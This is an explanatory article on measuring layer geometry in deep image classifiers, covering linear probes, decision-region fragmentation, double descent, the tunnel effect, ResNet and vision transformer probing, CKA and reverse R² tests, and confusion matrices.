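# Linear probes and decision-region fragmentation as measures of layer geometry in deep image classifiers

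## What does it mean to measure the geometry of a layer?

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are chains of steps called layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A list of numbers is also a point in space, so the output of a layer has a geometry, which includes how the frogs and the trucks lie relative to each other and what the border between them looks like. The best-known way to measure this geometry is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the output of one layer. Newer scores compare the regions that classifiers assign to each class, or count the pieces that those regions fall into.

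### From pixels to a class

Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It contains 60,000 colour images in ten non-overlapping classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel. An image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space called the input space. Most points in that space are images that look like static, and photographs occupy only a small part of it.

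A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. Each unit that outputs one number is called a neuron, and that number is its activation. A layer's representation of an image is the vector of activations it produces for that image. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, write the representation as a function from images to vectors with one entry per neuron in the layer. Each layer therefore has its own space, usually with a different number of dimensions from the input space, and each image is a point in it.

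The network's last step is much simpler than the rest. It takes a representation h and gives class i the score wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a vector of weights and bᵢ is a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities without changing their order, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Because the last step is linear, it can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so the earlier layers must rearrange the images until flat boundaries can separate the classes.

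Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that no layer adds information about the image, because each one works only from the output of the layer before. But the information becomes easier for a simple classifier to use from one layer to the next. They compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of a computer file that contains at least as much information about the same lion. Only the photograph would help a person escape in time. They also note that training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes separable by flat cuts. Any separability in the middle layers is a by-product, which is a good reason to measure it instead of assuming it.

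### Decision regions and the two spaces

A classifier labels every possible input, even an unrecognizable one. The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs given that label. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where their scores are equal, fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = 0. Only the part of this set where no third class scores higher separates the two regions. CIFAR-10 inputs have 3,072 dimensions and the equation removes one, so a boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface, which need not be flat.

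Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) hold in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that the boundaries in input space describe a classifier entirely. This is true of the labels it assigns, but two networks with identical boundaries could compute those labels in quite different layers, and the boundaries would not show the difference. An intermediate layer has no boundaries of its own until someone attaches a classifier to it, such as a linear probe. One can then draw the probe's decision regions in either the layer's representation space or image space, and they can look very different in the two.

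The decision regions of a linear classifier are always convex in representation space. Suppose class i has the highest score at two points. Each score changes at a constant rate along the straight segment between them, so class i has the highest score along the whole segment. Each region is therefore a single piece, and a classifier with ten classes has at most ten pieces, regardless of its accuracy.

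This guarantee does not hold in input space, because the layers below the probe can fold the space. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the task is to tell numbers near zero from numbers far from zero. A layer has two neurons. The first outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The input 2 becomes the point (2, 0), −2 becomes (0, 2), and 0.5 becomes (0.5, 0). A linear rule classifies an input as "far" when the two activations add up to more than 1, so the "far" region in the plane of representations is everything on one side of a straight line. On the input line, the same region is two separate pieces, the numbers below −1 and the numbers above 1. The straight path from (2, 0) to (0, 2) stays inside the "far" region, but no input produces the points between its ends, such as (1, 1).

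A count of decision-region fragments means little unless we know which space the fragments are in. Sharon and Dar work in input space. They pass points from that space through the network to the layer being studied and record the probe's prediction for each one.

Nobody can look at thousands of dimensions directly. People often project all the points onto a plane, but Paiton and colleagues object that projection distorts distances and can put points that are far apart on the same spot. The alternative is to take a cross-section by choosing a plane through the space and colouring only the points that lie on it. This preserves distances within the plane but shows nothing outside it. The region scores are based on cross-sections of this kind.

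### Networks, datasets and optimizers

The traditional design for images is the convolutional network. Its layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so each neuron in an early layer responds to a small patch. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet, a family of convolutional networks, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had found that very deep plain networks fitted even their training images worse than shallower ones did. They used shortcut connections to fix this. Each shortcut adds the input of a short stack of layers to the stack's output, so the stack only has to compute a correction. ResNet-18 has 17 convolutional layers and one final linear layer.

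Researchers often change the size of ResNet-18 by varying a single width parameter, k. The network has four blocks of layers after the first convolution, with k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters respectively, and the standard version uses k = 64. A smaller k reduces both the network's capacity and the dimension of its representations.

The vision transformer, or ViT, uses little convolution. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector, and fed the sequence to a transformer, the design used in language models. In every layer, self-attention lets each patch's vector draw on all the others. Their base model has 12 layers, 768 numbers per patch and 86 million parameters. A ViT has to learn from data most of what a convolutional network has built in about which pixels are neighbours, so it needs many training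 images. The largest model reached 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on hundreds of millions of other images. By contrast, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) trained a small six-layer ViT on CIFAR-10 and got about 75%, against 95% for ResNet-18. A difference in geometry between the two designs may therefore be partly due to a difference in accuracy.

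The experiments use two datasets besides CIFAR-10. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced SVHN, which contains over 600,000 digits cropped from Street View photographs of house numbers. Like CIFAR-10, it has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel images. TensorFlow lists 73,257 of them for training and 26,032 for testing, with the rest as extras. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, at 64 by 64 pixels according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*; Sharon and Dar shrink them to 32 by 32. The images in all three datasets are small by current standards, which keeps the experiments computationally manageable, since the region scores need a very large number of evaluations.

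Training means lowering a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct labels low probability. The gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient on a small batch of images, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its gradient, and repeats with the next batch. Adam, the other common optimizer, also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so that weights with small gradients still move enough. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Sharon and Dar mostly train for 4,000 epochs, far longer than good accuracy requires, to see what happens after the network has fitted its data.

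### Perfect fitting and double descent

A network reaches perfect fitting when it classifies practically all its training images as labelled. Sharon and Dar set the threshold at a training error below 0.001, which on CIFAR-10 means fewer than 50 errors in 50,000 images. Large networks easily fit their training data this well because they have enough parameters to fit even random labels (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019, *Deep Double Descent*). Perfect fitting alone is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything true about the image classes.

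Experimenters exploit this by adding label noise, which means deliberately mislabeling some of the training images. In Nakkiran and colleagues' version, each image keeps its correct label with probability 1 − p and otherwise gets a random wrong one, and the wrong labels stay the same throughout training. With p = 20%, about 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images have a wrong label. A network that fits all of them must classify some ordinary images of frogs as trucks, so its decision region for trucks must include those images.

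The interpolation threshold is the model size at which perfect fitting first becomes possible. Classical statistics predicts that test error falls as a model grows, reaches a minimum, and then climbs as the model starts to fit accidental patterns in its training set. For many models, however, test error peaks near the threshold and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues described this curve in general terms in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) and named it double descent. In the experiments of Somepalli and colleagues with ResNet-18 and 20% label noise, test error reaches its first low point at width k = 4, peaks at about k = 10, and then keeps falling up to the standard width of k = 64. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same rise and fall in test error over the training epochs of a single large network.

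For a given architecture, the threshold moves towards larger models with more training images, more label noise, or data augmentation (showing the network shifted and mirrored copies of the images). Estimates of its location also differ. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) puts it at a width of 18 for ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, and finds the peak in test error at a somewhat smaller width. Some of the difference probably comes from how close to zero the training error must be to count as fitting the data.

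Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak informally, in geometrical terms. At the threshold, effectively only one setting of the model fits the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels "will destroy its global structure". A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels without much damage elsewhere. Mathematicians have worked this out for linear regression and a few other simple models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a complete theory for deep networks as still missing.

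Double descent has limited practical importance. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, Nakkiran and colleagues saw test error plateau without a real peak, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally fails to appear in scaling studies of vision transformers. It is useful here as a test bed. By varying a single parameter, k, an experimenter gets a series of networks whose decision regions should differ if the informal explanation is right, though the experimenter cannot confirm that they do from test error alone.

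### What one can ask of a layer

The most basic geometric property of a layer is whether flat boundaries can separate the classes there. A linear probe's accuracy indicates how well they can, as a single percentage.

A linear probe's accuracy does not determine where its decision boundaries run. Two probes trained on the same layer at different stages of training may both classify 80% of the images correctly and still assign different classes to much of the space between those images. Detecting such differences requires comparing the probes' predictions at points outside the dataset.

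Geometry also includes how fragmented the decision regions are. A classifier can reach 100% accuracy on the training images of frogs with one large frog region, or with a main region and several small separate ones around the difficult images.

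## What does a linear probe tell us about a layer?

A linear probe separates the classes at an earlier layer as well as it can with flat boundaries, just as the network's own last step does at the end. Alain and Bengio proposed fitting a probe at every layer to track how the separation changes through the network. They found that each layer's probe usually separated the classes a little better than the one before. This pattern holds fairly well when the probe's task is the one the network learned, but much less well on new tasks.

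### How to fit a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights. The network can be fully trained, or a snapshot from partway through training.
2. Run every training image through the network as far as the chosen layer, and record the representation h.
3. Fit a classifier softmax(Wh + b) to these representations and their labels. W has one row of weights per class, and b has one constant per class.
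4. Run held-out images through the same layer and count how many the probe classifies correctly.
5. Repeat at the next layer with a new probe.

For ten classes and a representation of 512 numbers, W holds 5,120 weights and b holds ten constants. Running the network is the slow step, but each image needs it only once because the representations can be stored. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from the same family as ResNet-18, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through the network but read about 6,000 stored representations per second from disk.

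Held-out images are essential for measuring a probe's accuracy because a probe on a wide layer can memorize its training set. If a layer has more activations than training images, flat boundaries can almost always fit any labels, including random ones. Accuracy on the training images would then be 100% regardless of what the layer had learned.

The probe's loss must not change the network. In ordinary training, gradients flow backwards from the loss through every layer. If the probe's gradients did this too, they would push the layer to make its classes more separable, so the probe would alter the separability it is meant to measure. Alain and Bengio block the gradient where the probe attaches. Their diagrams mark this point with a diode, which passes current in only one direction.

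Fitting a probe is a much easier problem than training a network. The cross-entropy loss for an image with correct class y is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to y, which works out as

L = −(w_y·h + b_y) + log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ·h + bᵢ).

Since h is fixed, each score wᵢ·h + bᵢ is a linear function of the probe's weights and constants, and so is the first term. The second term is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is convex (bowl-shaped). The loss over the whole training set is a sum of convex functions, so it is also convex and has no false minima where fitting could get stuck. Two researchers who probe the same layer should therefore get nearly the same accuracy, which makes it reasonable to treat the result as a property of the layer.

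If flat boundaries can separate the training representations perfectly, the probe's loss has no minimum. Larger weights always make the probe more confident and the loss slightly lower, so the exact boundaries depend on when the fitting stops. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, avoid this with a common method. They rescale each activation to have mean zero and variance one and add a penalty for large weights, which leaves a single best set of weights.

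The early layers of convolutional networks are hard to probe in full because they have a separate activation for every filter at every position. One representation in Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, has 426,320 activations, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need about 426 million weights. Alain and Bengio instead kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations at each probed point, and acknowledged that this was not quite fair. A layer with 4,000 activations keeps a quarter of them, while the widest keeps one in 426. However, 13 of their 17 probes were at points with more than 100,000 activations, so most comparisons are between layers that lost a similar share. The usual alternative is pooling, which averages each filter's activations over all positions and so discards where in the image a pattern appeared. With either method, the probe tests a reduced version of the layer and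 may understate how separable the full representation is.

### Why a layer can help without adding information

No layer adds information about the class Y, so H(Y|h) ≥ H(Y|X), where h is the layer's representation and the conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures how much uncertainty about Y remains once the image X is known. Alain and Bengio conclude that entropy is the wrong tool for studying layers, and instead use a practical criterion, how well a linear classifier can use the representation as it stands.

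The earlier example of numbers near zero and far from zero shows the difference. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and "far" means below −1 or above 1. A linear classifier on the raw input can cut the number line only once, so it gets at most 75% right. It gets 100% after a layer with two neurons that output the positive part of x and the positive part of −x. The two activations contain the same information as x, since subtracting the second from the first gives x back.

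A linear probe can fail even when a layer's activations fully determine the labels. Alain and Bengio generated random points in 128 dimensions and labelled them by which side of a flat boundary they lay on. They then passed the points through an untrained network of 32 layers with 128 neurons each. Averaged over 100 such datasets, probe error rose from essentially zero at the input towards 50%, which is chance level, at the deepest layers. Yet every step in this network is in principle reversible, because a square matrix of random weights almost certainly has an inverse and the activation function only halves negative values. The last layer's activations therefore still fully determined the labels.

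Even where flat boundaries do separate the classes, the representation may lack a stronger kind of order. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) point out in *Do vision models know that three is three?* that a probe may separate twos from threes although the change from two to three points in different directions for handwritten digits and for groups of spheres. (Their "fragmentation score" measures this mismatch, and is unrelated to fragments of decision regions.)

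### The first experiments

Alain and Bengio put a probe before and after each operation in their smallest real network, which classifies MNIST handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Even before training, probe error (the share of test images misclassified) fell from 8% to 2% with depth. The biggest drop came at the first operation that replaces negative values with zero. After ten epochs of training, error also fell with depth at every operation except in the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly.

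Random weights made the digits easier to separate but the artificial points harder. One likely reason is that the artificial classes were already perfectly separable and could only become less so. Probe results can improve with depth even when the network has learned nothing, so it is worth probing an untrained copy for comparison.

The larger tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In Inception v3, after two weeks of training, probe error fell almost without interruption from the first probe to the last. In a trained ResNet-50, it fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, with a slight rise after the eighth of the network's 16 blocks. Random guessing would give an error of 0.999, so a linear classifier can barely classify images from the raw pixels. The improvement is gradual and spread across many layers.

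Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose networks that they had designed badly on purpose. They stacked 128 fully connected layers to classify MNIST, far more than the task needs and too many for ordinary training to work. They then added a shortcut from the input to layer 64. With the shortcut the network trained, and its loss fell as if nothing were wrong. But the probes showed that the first half of the network passed on no useful signal, even after long training. Although the weights there were not zero, the network used the shortcut to bypass those 63 layers.

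A different repair worked better. They attached an extra linear classifier at every 16th layer and let the gradients of these classifiers flow into the network. All 128 layers then trained successfully, although the network's final error was still unimpressive. The extra classifiers were mathematically the same as probes, except that their gradients were not blocked. This shows how strongly a probe could distort a layer if a researcher forgot to block its gradient.

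These demonstrations use only a few networks, and the 128-layer ones are deliberately extreme. Still, the demonstrations show that probes can detect faults that are not apparent from the loss.

### Does separability always rise with depth?

Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability increases monotonically with depth, and suggested investigating why. Their trained networks show only tiny exceptions. But later work found that separability often rises very little across much of a network's depth.

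In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted probes throughout three kinds of network and recorded the first layer where probe accuracy reached 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy. VGG-19 is an older convolutional design without shortcuts, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Network | Layers | Dataset | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
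|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |

In VGG-19, the first seven layers account for almost all of the separation between the ten classes. Masarczyk and colleagues call the other twelve layers, which add very little, the tunnel. In fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of depth, so adding layers only lengthened it. The tunnel was generally shorter when there were more classes. This may be why Alain and Bengio found that linear probes kept improving up to the last block of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

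The tunnel layers still matter to the network's performance, which deteriorated badly when Masarczyk and colleagues reset those layers' weights to their values from before training. Within the tunnel, representations of images in the same class move closer together, and the centres of the classes move apart. In VGG-19 and the fully connected network, the number of dimensions in which the representations vary appreciably falls to roughly the number of classes. These changes barely affect probe accuracy, because flat boundaries could already separate the classes at the start of the tunnel.

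This compression is harmful when the network is reused for another task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and fitted probes to recognize ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then declined. Presumably the tunnel discards differences between images that don't help distinguish the original ten classes but do help distinguish the new ones.

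### ResNets and vision transformers

Vision transformers were still new in 2021, and it was unclear whether their layers did the same work as those of convolutional networks. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used probes as one of several ways to compare them. They gave each probe only ten training images per ImageNet class, so a representation scores well only if a probe can find its class boundaries from a small sample. They fitted the probes by least squares, which has an exact solution, instead of minimizing cross-entropy. The target was 1 for the correct class and −1 for all others. Their accuracies are therefore not directly comparable with Alain and Bengio's.

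The networks in the main comparison had all trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. The intermediate layers of the larger ViTs had clearly higher probe accuracy than those of the ResNets. Early ResNet layers have fewer filters than late ones, so pooling would leave their probes with fewer input values. Raghu and colleagues compensated by pooling in a way that kept more values, but this made very little difference.

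Probe accuracy depended on the training data as well as the architecture. When Raghu and colleagues trained the two largest ViTs on ImageNet alone, accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower, even in the middle layers. A comparison of ResNet and ViT layers may therefore give quite different results on a small dataset than on a large one.

Raghu and colleagues also had to choose which vector to probe, a question that hardly arises with convolutional networks. A standard ViT adds an extra vector, the class token, to the vectors for the image patches, and computes its answer from the class token alone. In the higher layers of such a network, probes on individual patch vectors did poorly. They then trained a ViT that averaged its patch vectors to get the answer. At its last layer, a probe on a single patch vector did about as well as a probe on the average. A report of a ViT layer's probe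 accuracy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which vector was probed.

### Which layer is best for a new task?

Researchers traditionally fit a classifier for new data to a network's last layer. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested this practice on images that differ systematically from the training set. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds against land or water. In the training images, the background usually matches the kind of bird, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. The relevant measure is accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, such as water birds over land.

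Uselis and Oh first fitted probes using only the original training images. On Waterbirds, a probe on the last representation of a ResNet-50 reached 79.4% on the worst group, and one on the best earlier layer reached 87.1%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with a similar built-in imbalance, the figures were 56.0% and 82.0%.

When the probe could also learn from the new kind of images in Waterbirds, the last representation gave 93.9% and the one before it 94.0%, so flat boundaries can separate the birds about equally well at both layers. A boundary fitted only to the old images, however, classifies the new ones better at the earlier layer (86.7%) than at the last (79.4%). Uselis and Oh offer a partial explanation from the face datasets, where new images from under-represented groups lie unusually far from the training images of the same group in the last representation, and less so in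 earlier ones. This fits the result but does not show that the distance causes the errors.

The best layer varied from one dataset to another, so Uselis and Oh needed some labelled images of the new kind to choose it, even when they fitted the probe without them. The benefit of using an earlier layer also depended on the architecture. With plenty of new images for fitting, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the last representation by 16.8 percentage points on a coloured version of MNIST and by 6.3 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For ViTs the gains were 1.1 and 1.3 points, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images the best earlier layer did 0.2 points worse than the last representation.

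Odonnat and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale, using 18 datasets and 15 vision transformers with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. One of their smaller experiments helps most to reconcile the conflicting results. They fitted probes at every layer of a ViT trained on 14 million ImageNet photographs, then trained the whole network further on the new task and fitted the probes again. Before the extra training, the last-layer probe did well on photographs of flowers, which resemble the original data. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy speckle noise, accuracy was highest at intermediate layers and fell towards the last layer. After the extra training, accuracy rose steadily to the last layer on every dataset.

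This supports Alain and Bengio's view that rising separability is a by-product of training the last layer to separate the classes. If the last layer was trained on different classes or very different images, there is no particular reason to expect it to be the best. Odonnat and colleagues also fitted probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. The more severe the corruption, the earlier the best layer tended to be.

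### Where inside a transformer block?

A transformer "layer" is a block of several operations. After self-attention, a small feedforward network lengthens each patch's vector (from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers in the ViT with 307 million parameters), applies a non-linear function, and shortens the vector to its original length. Most researchers probe only the block's final output. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points inside every block, averaging over the image patches each time.

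Probing the long vector just after the non-linear function gave the highest accuracy in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 5.9% for probing the end of the block. In the last block of the ViT with 307 million parameters, moving the probe from the end of the block to the long vector raised average accuracy from 66.0% to 68.2%. In the ViT with 86 million parameters, the same move lowered it from 61.8% to 55.2%, and the long vectors of earlier blocks worked better. Always making this move improved accuracy in 63.7% of combinations.

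The gains from choosing the best point for each dataset are larger, but Odonnat and colleagues describe them as upper bounds, because they chose the point by its accuracy on the test images. The 307-million-parameter ViT has 24 blocks and so 192 points to choose from. Some of the test sets contain 2,000 images. At that size, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so much of a one-point gain could be luck. The largest gains are too big for luck to explain much of them. On images with speckle noise, the best point in the smallest ViT reached 70.6%, compared with 60.1% at the end of the last block.

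Odonnat and colleagues conclude that length alone does not explain the long vector's advantage. More numbers give a linear probe more freedom, so they also probed the equally long vector just before the non-linear function. Probes on that vector averaged only 64.3% accuracy in the 307-million-parameter ViT, lower than probes at the end of the block.

This check is weaker than it looks because the 4,096 numbers before the non-linear function are all weighted sums of the same 1,024 numbers, plus constants. Averaging over patches does not change that. A linear probe on the 4,096 can therefore only draw boundaries that it could already draw using the 1,024. Only the non-linear function makes new boundaries possible. A better control would lengthen the vector with random weights and then apply the same non-linear function. If probes improved just as much, the advantage would come from the expansion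 itself and not from anything the block had learned.

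## What can probe accuracy miss?

Two layers with the same probe accuracy can have very different geometry. A probe can also do well on a layer that has learned nothing, or pick up information that the rest of the network never uses. Researchers have standard checks for some of these problems but not all.

### Stretching a layer does not change its best probe

Suppose someone multiplies every representation h at a layer by an invertible matrix A. This can rotate, stretch or shear the space, but it never flattens it. The new representation is h′ = Ah. If a probe on the old layer computes the scores Wh + b, then a probe on the new layer with weights W′ = WA⁻¹ computes

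W′h′ + b = WA⁻¹Ah + b = Wh + b.

For any given image, the two probes produce identical scores and therefore the same class. The argument also works in reverse, so the best achievable accuracy is the same at both layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, make the same point about a network's own layers, where the next layer's weights can compensate for A. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) states that the lowest achievable probe loss also stays the same.

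A layer's geometry can change a great deal while probe accuracy stays the same. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for every frog and −1 for every truck, and the second varies evenly between −1 and 1 within both classes. Now divide the first activation by 1,000. A boundary at zero still separates the classes perfectly, with a weight 1,000 times larger. But a frog and a truck may now be only 0.002 apart, while two frogs can be almost 2 apart. A disturbance of 0.01 can now move a frog's activations across the boundary, which it could not do before. The difference between the classes falls from 75% of the layer's variance to about 0.0003%.

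Only the best possible probe has this invariance. A penalty on large weights makes the stretched layer harder to fit, because its probe needs a large weight. Stopping training early has a similar effect, since gradient descent makes progress first along the directions with the most variance, as Kornblith and colleagues note. Rescaling each activation to variance one, as Odonnat and colleagues did, would correct the problem in the frog example but not a stretch along a mixture of activations. The accuracy of a real probe therefore depends somewhat on how the variance is spread, but the penalty and the stopping time change that dependence.

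Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same images without using labels, does respond to stretching. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged. Shkolnikov (2026) compared CKA with probe results on large pretrained vision models. The probes predicted finger-joint angles from photographs of hands and were scored by R², the share of the variation in a target that the predictions account for. Five models reached nearly the same R², about 0.55. Two of them, SigLIP 2 and CLIP, differed by only 0.008 in R², although their CKA was 0.41. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were much more alike, with a CKA of 0.88, yet their R² differed by 0.033. Across 28 pairs of models, CKA had practically no correlation with the difference in R².

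Two layers can have equally good probes and still differ in CKA. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two layers agree, averaged over many possible tasks, whereas a probe tests only one. Shkolnikov adds that the joint angles are only five numbers, while the representations have about a thousand, so many different arrangements can have equally good probes.

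### Random features and the reverse test

A high probe score need not mean that a layer has learned anything about the target. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from a classical result about random features. A random feature is a function of the image with randomly drawn settings, such as a neuron in an untrained network. Many smooth targets z, such as the position of an object, equal a weighted average of such functions over all possible settings. With only d random features, a weighted sum can approximate that average with an expected squared error of at most

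K²R²/d,

where K limits the size of the features and R measures how complicated the target is. (This R has nothing to do with R².) A weighted sum of features is exactly what a linear probe computes. With enough random features, some probe will therefore read out the target almost perfectly. The result guarantees only that good weights exist, and finding them may take many labelled images.

To detect this situation, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the probe around. The usual "forward" test predicts the target z from the representation h. The reverse test predicts h from z, with a matrix V and a constant vector c chosen to minimize the squared error:

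reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − Vz − c‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

Here E is the average over images. The denominator is the total variance of the representation, and the numerator is the part that z cannot explain linearly. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, two of which are the targets. The forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is 0.02, because 98% of the variance is in activations uncorrelated with the targets.

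The best prediction of h from class labels is the average representation of the image's class. Reverse R² is then the share of variance that lies between the class averages, which fell from 75% to almost nothing in the frog example. It should rise in the tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues described, where classes contract and move apart while probe accuracy barely changes.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the test in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They drew pairs of numbers between −1 and 1, passed each pair through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and trained a small network to recover the original pair from the outputs. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the forward R² was 1.000 with or without weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training. The reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. Untrained networks also reached a forward R² of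 about 1 once they had roughly 100 neurons per layer, but their reverse R² levelled off near 0.2.

The effect of weight decay makes sense because the final linear step needs large weights to read a target from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the penalty is smaller if the network gives the target a direction with a lot of variance.

They then tested pretrained networks on cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. The targets were the objects' 12 position coordinates. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, DeiT and ResNet-50 learned to classify photographs, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

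| Network | Forward R², trained | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.257 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.169 | 0.024 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.224 | 0.028 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.186 | 0.020 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.174 | 0.020 |
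| ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.325 | 0.220 |

In the six vision transformers, training raised the reverse R² by a much larger proportion than the forward R², but most of the variance in every trained network was still unrelated to the positions. Part of the reason is that 12 targets can explain at most 12 dimensions of the representation, so if the representation varies in many more, even a perfect arrangement would have a reverse R² below 1. In one of the two drawing styles, this ceiling was 0.61 for the base DINOv3, and its actual reverse R² was about a third of that. Among the three sizes of DINOv3, the larger ones did at least as well on the forward test, but a smaller share of their variance was related to the positions.

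The base DINOv3 also shows how much the reverse test depends on stretching. Rescaling all of its directions to equal variance lowered the reverse R² from 0.18 to 0.01. This rescaling is an invertible linear map, so it cannot affect the best forward probe.

A high reverse R² doesn't prove that a network has learned. On simple images of a single coloured shape, the untrained DINOv3 scored 0.67 and the trained one 0.11. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that position, size and colour determine most of the pixels in such images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well. The raw pixels scored 0.84. A layer can also get a low score if it represents a target faithfully but along a curve. For two of the six combinations of transformer and simple dataset, whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher depended on how the researchers encoded the targets as numbers. The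 test is best read as a measure of how much of a layer's variance the chosen targets account for.

### Between the images

A boundary affects probe accuracy only by determining which side each test image falls on, and 10,000 test images leave nearly all of a 512-dimensional representation space empty.

Suppose a layer has one activation, which is −1 for every frog and 1 for every truck. One probe has its boundary at −0.5 and another has its boundary at 0.5. Both are 100% accurate, but they classify points between −0.5 and 0.5 differently, which is half of the segment between the frogs and the trucks.

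The labels of points between images mostly don't matter when test images closely resemble the training images, because those points hardly ever correspond to photographs. But new images that differ more from the training images can fall where a badly placed boundary causes errors, as in Uselis and Oh's experiments on birds with misleading backgrounds.

The region scores are designed to evaluate classifiers at such points, but they do not solve the stretching problem. For any input, the matching probes before and after a stretch predict the same class, so their decision regions in input space are identical.

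### Different mistakes, same accuracy

Two layers can have the same probe accuracy even when one has a specific defect. For example, a probe on each layer could reach 80% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The first probe might classify 80% of the images in every class correctly, while the second classifies eight classes perfectly but labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

A confusion matrix shows how a probe's errors are distributed among classes. The entry in row s and column t is the share of images from class s that the probe assigns to class t. When classes are equally common, accuracy is the average of the diagonal entries and does not depend on how the errors are distributed among the off-diagonal entries. There are 90 off-diagonal entries for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

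In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) computed confusion matrices for probes at several layers of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. They fitted the probes on 80% of the training images and computed the matrices on the other 20% and on the validation images. They fitted some probes to the true labels, to measure how separable the classes are, and others to the labels the network predicts, to follow the network's mistakes. The second kind is more useful for seeing what the network has learned at a given point in training.

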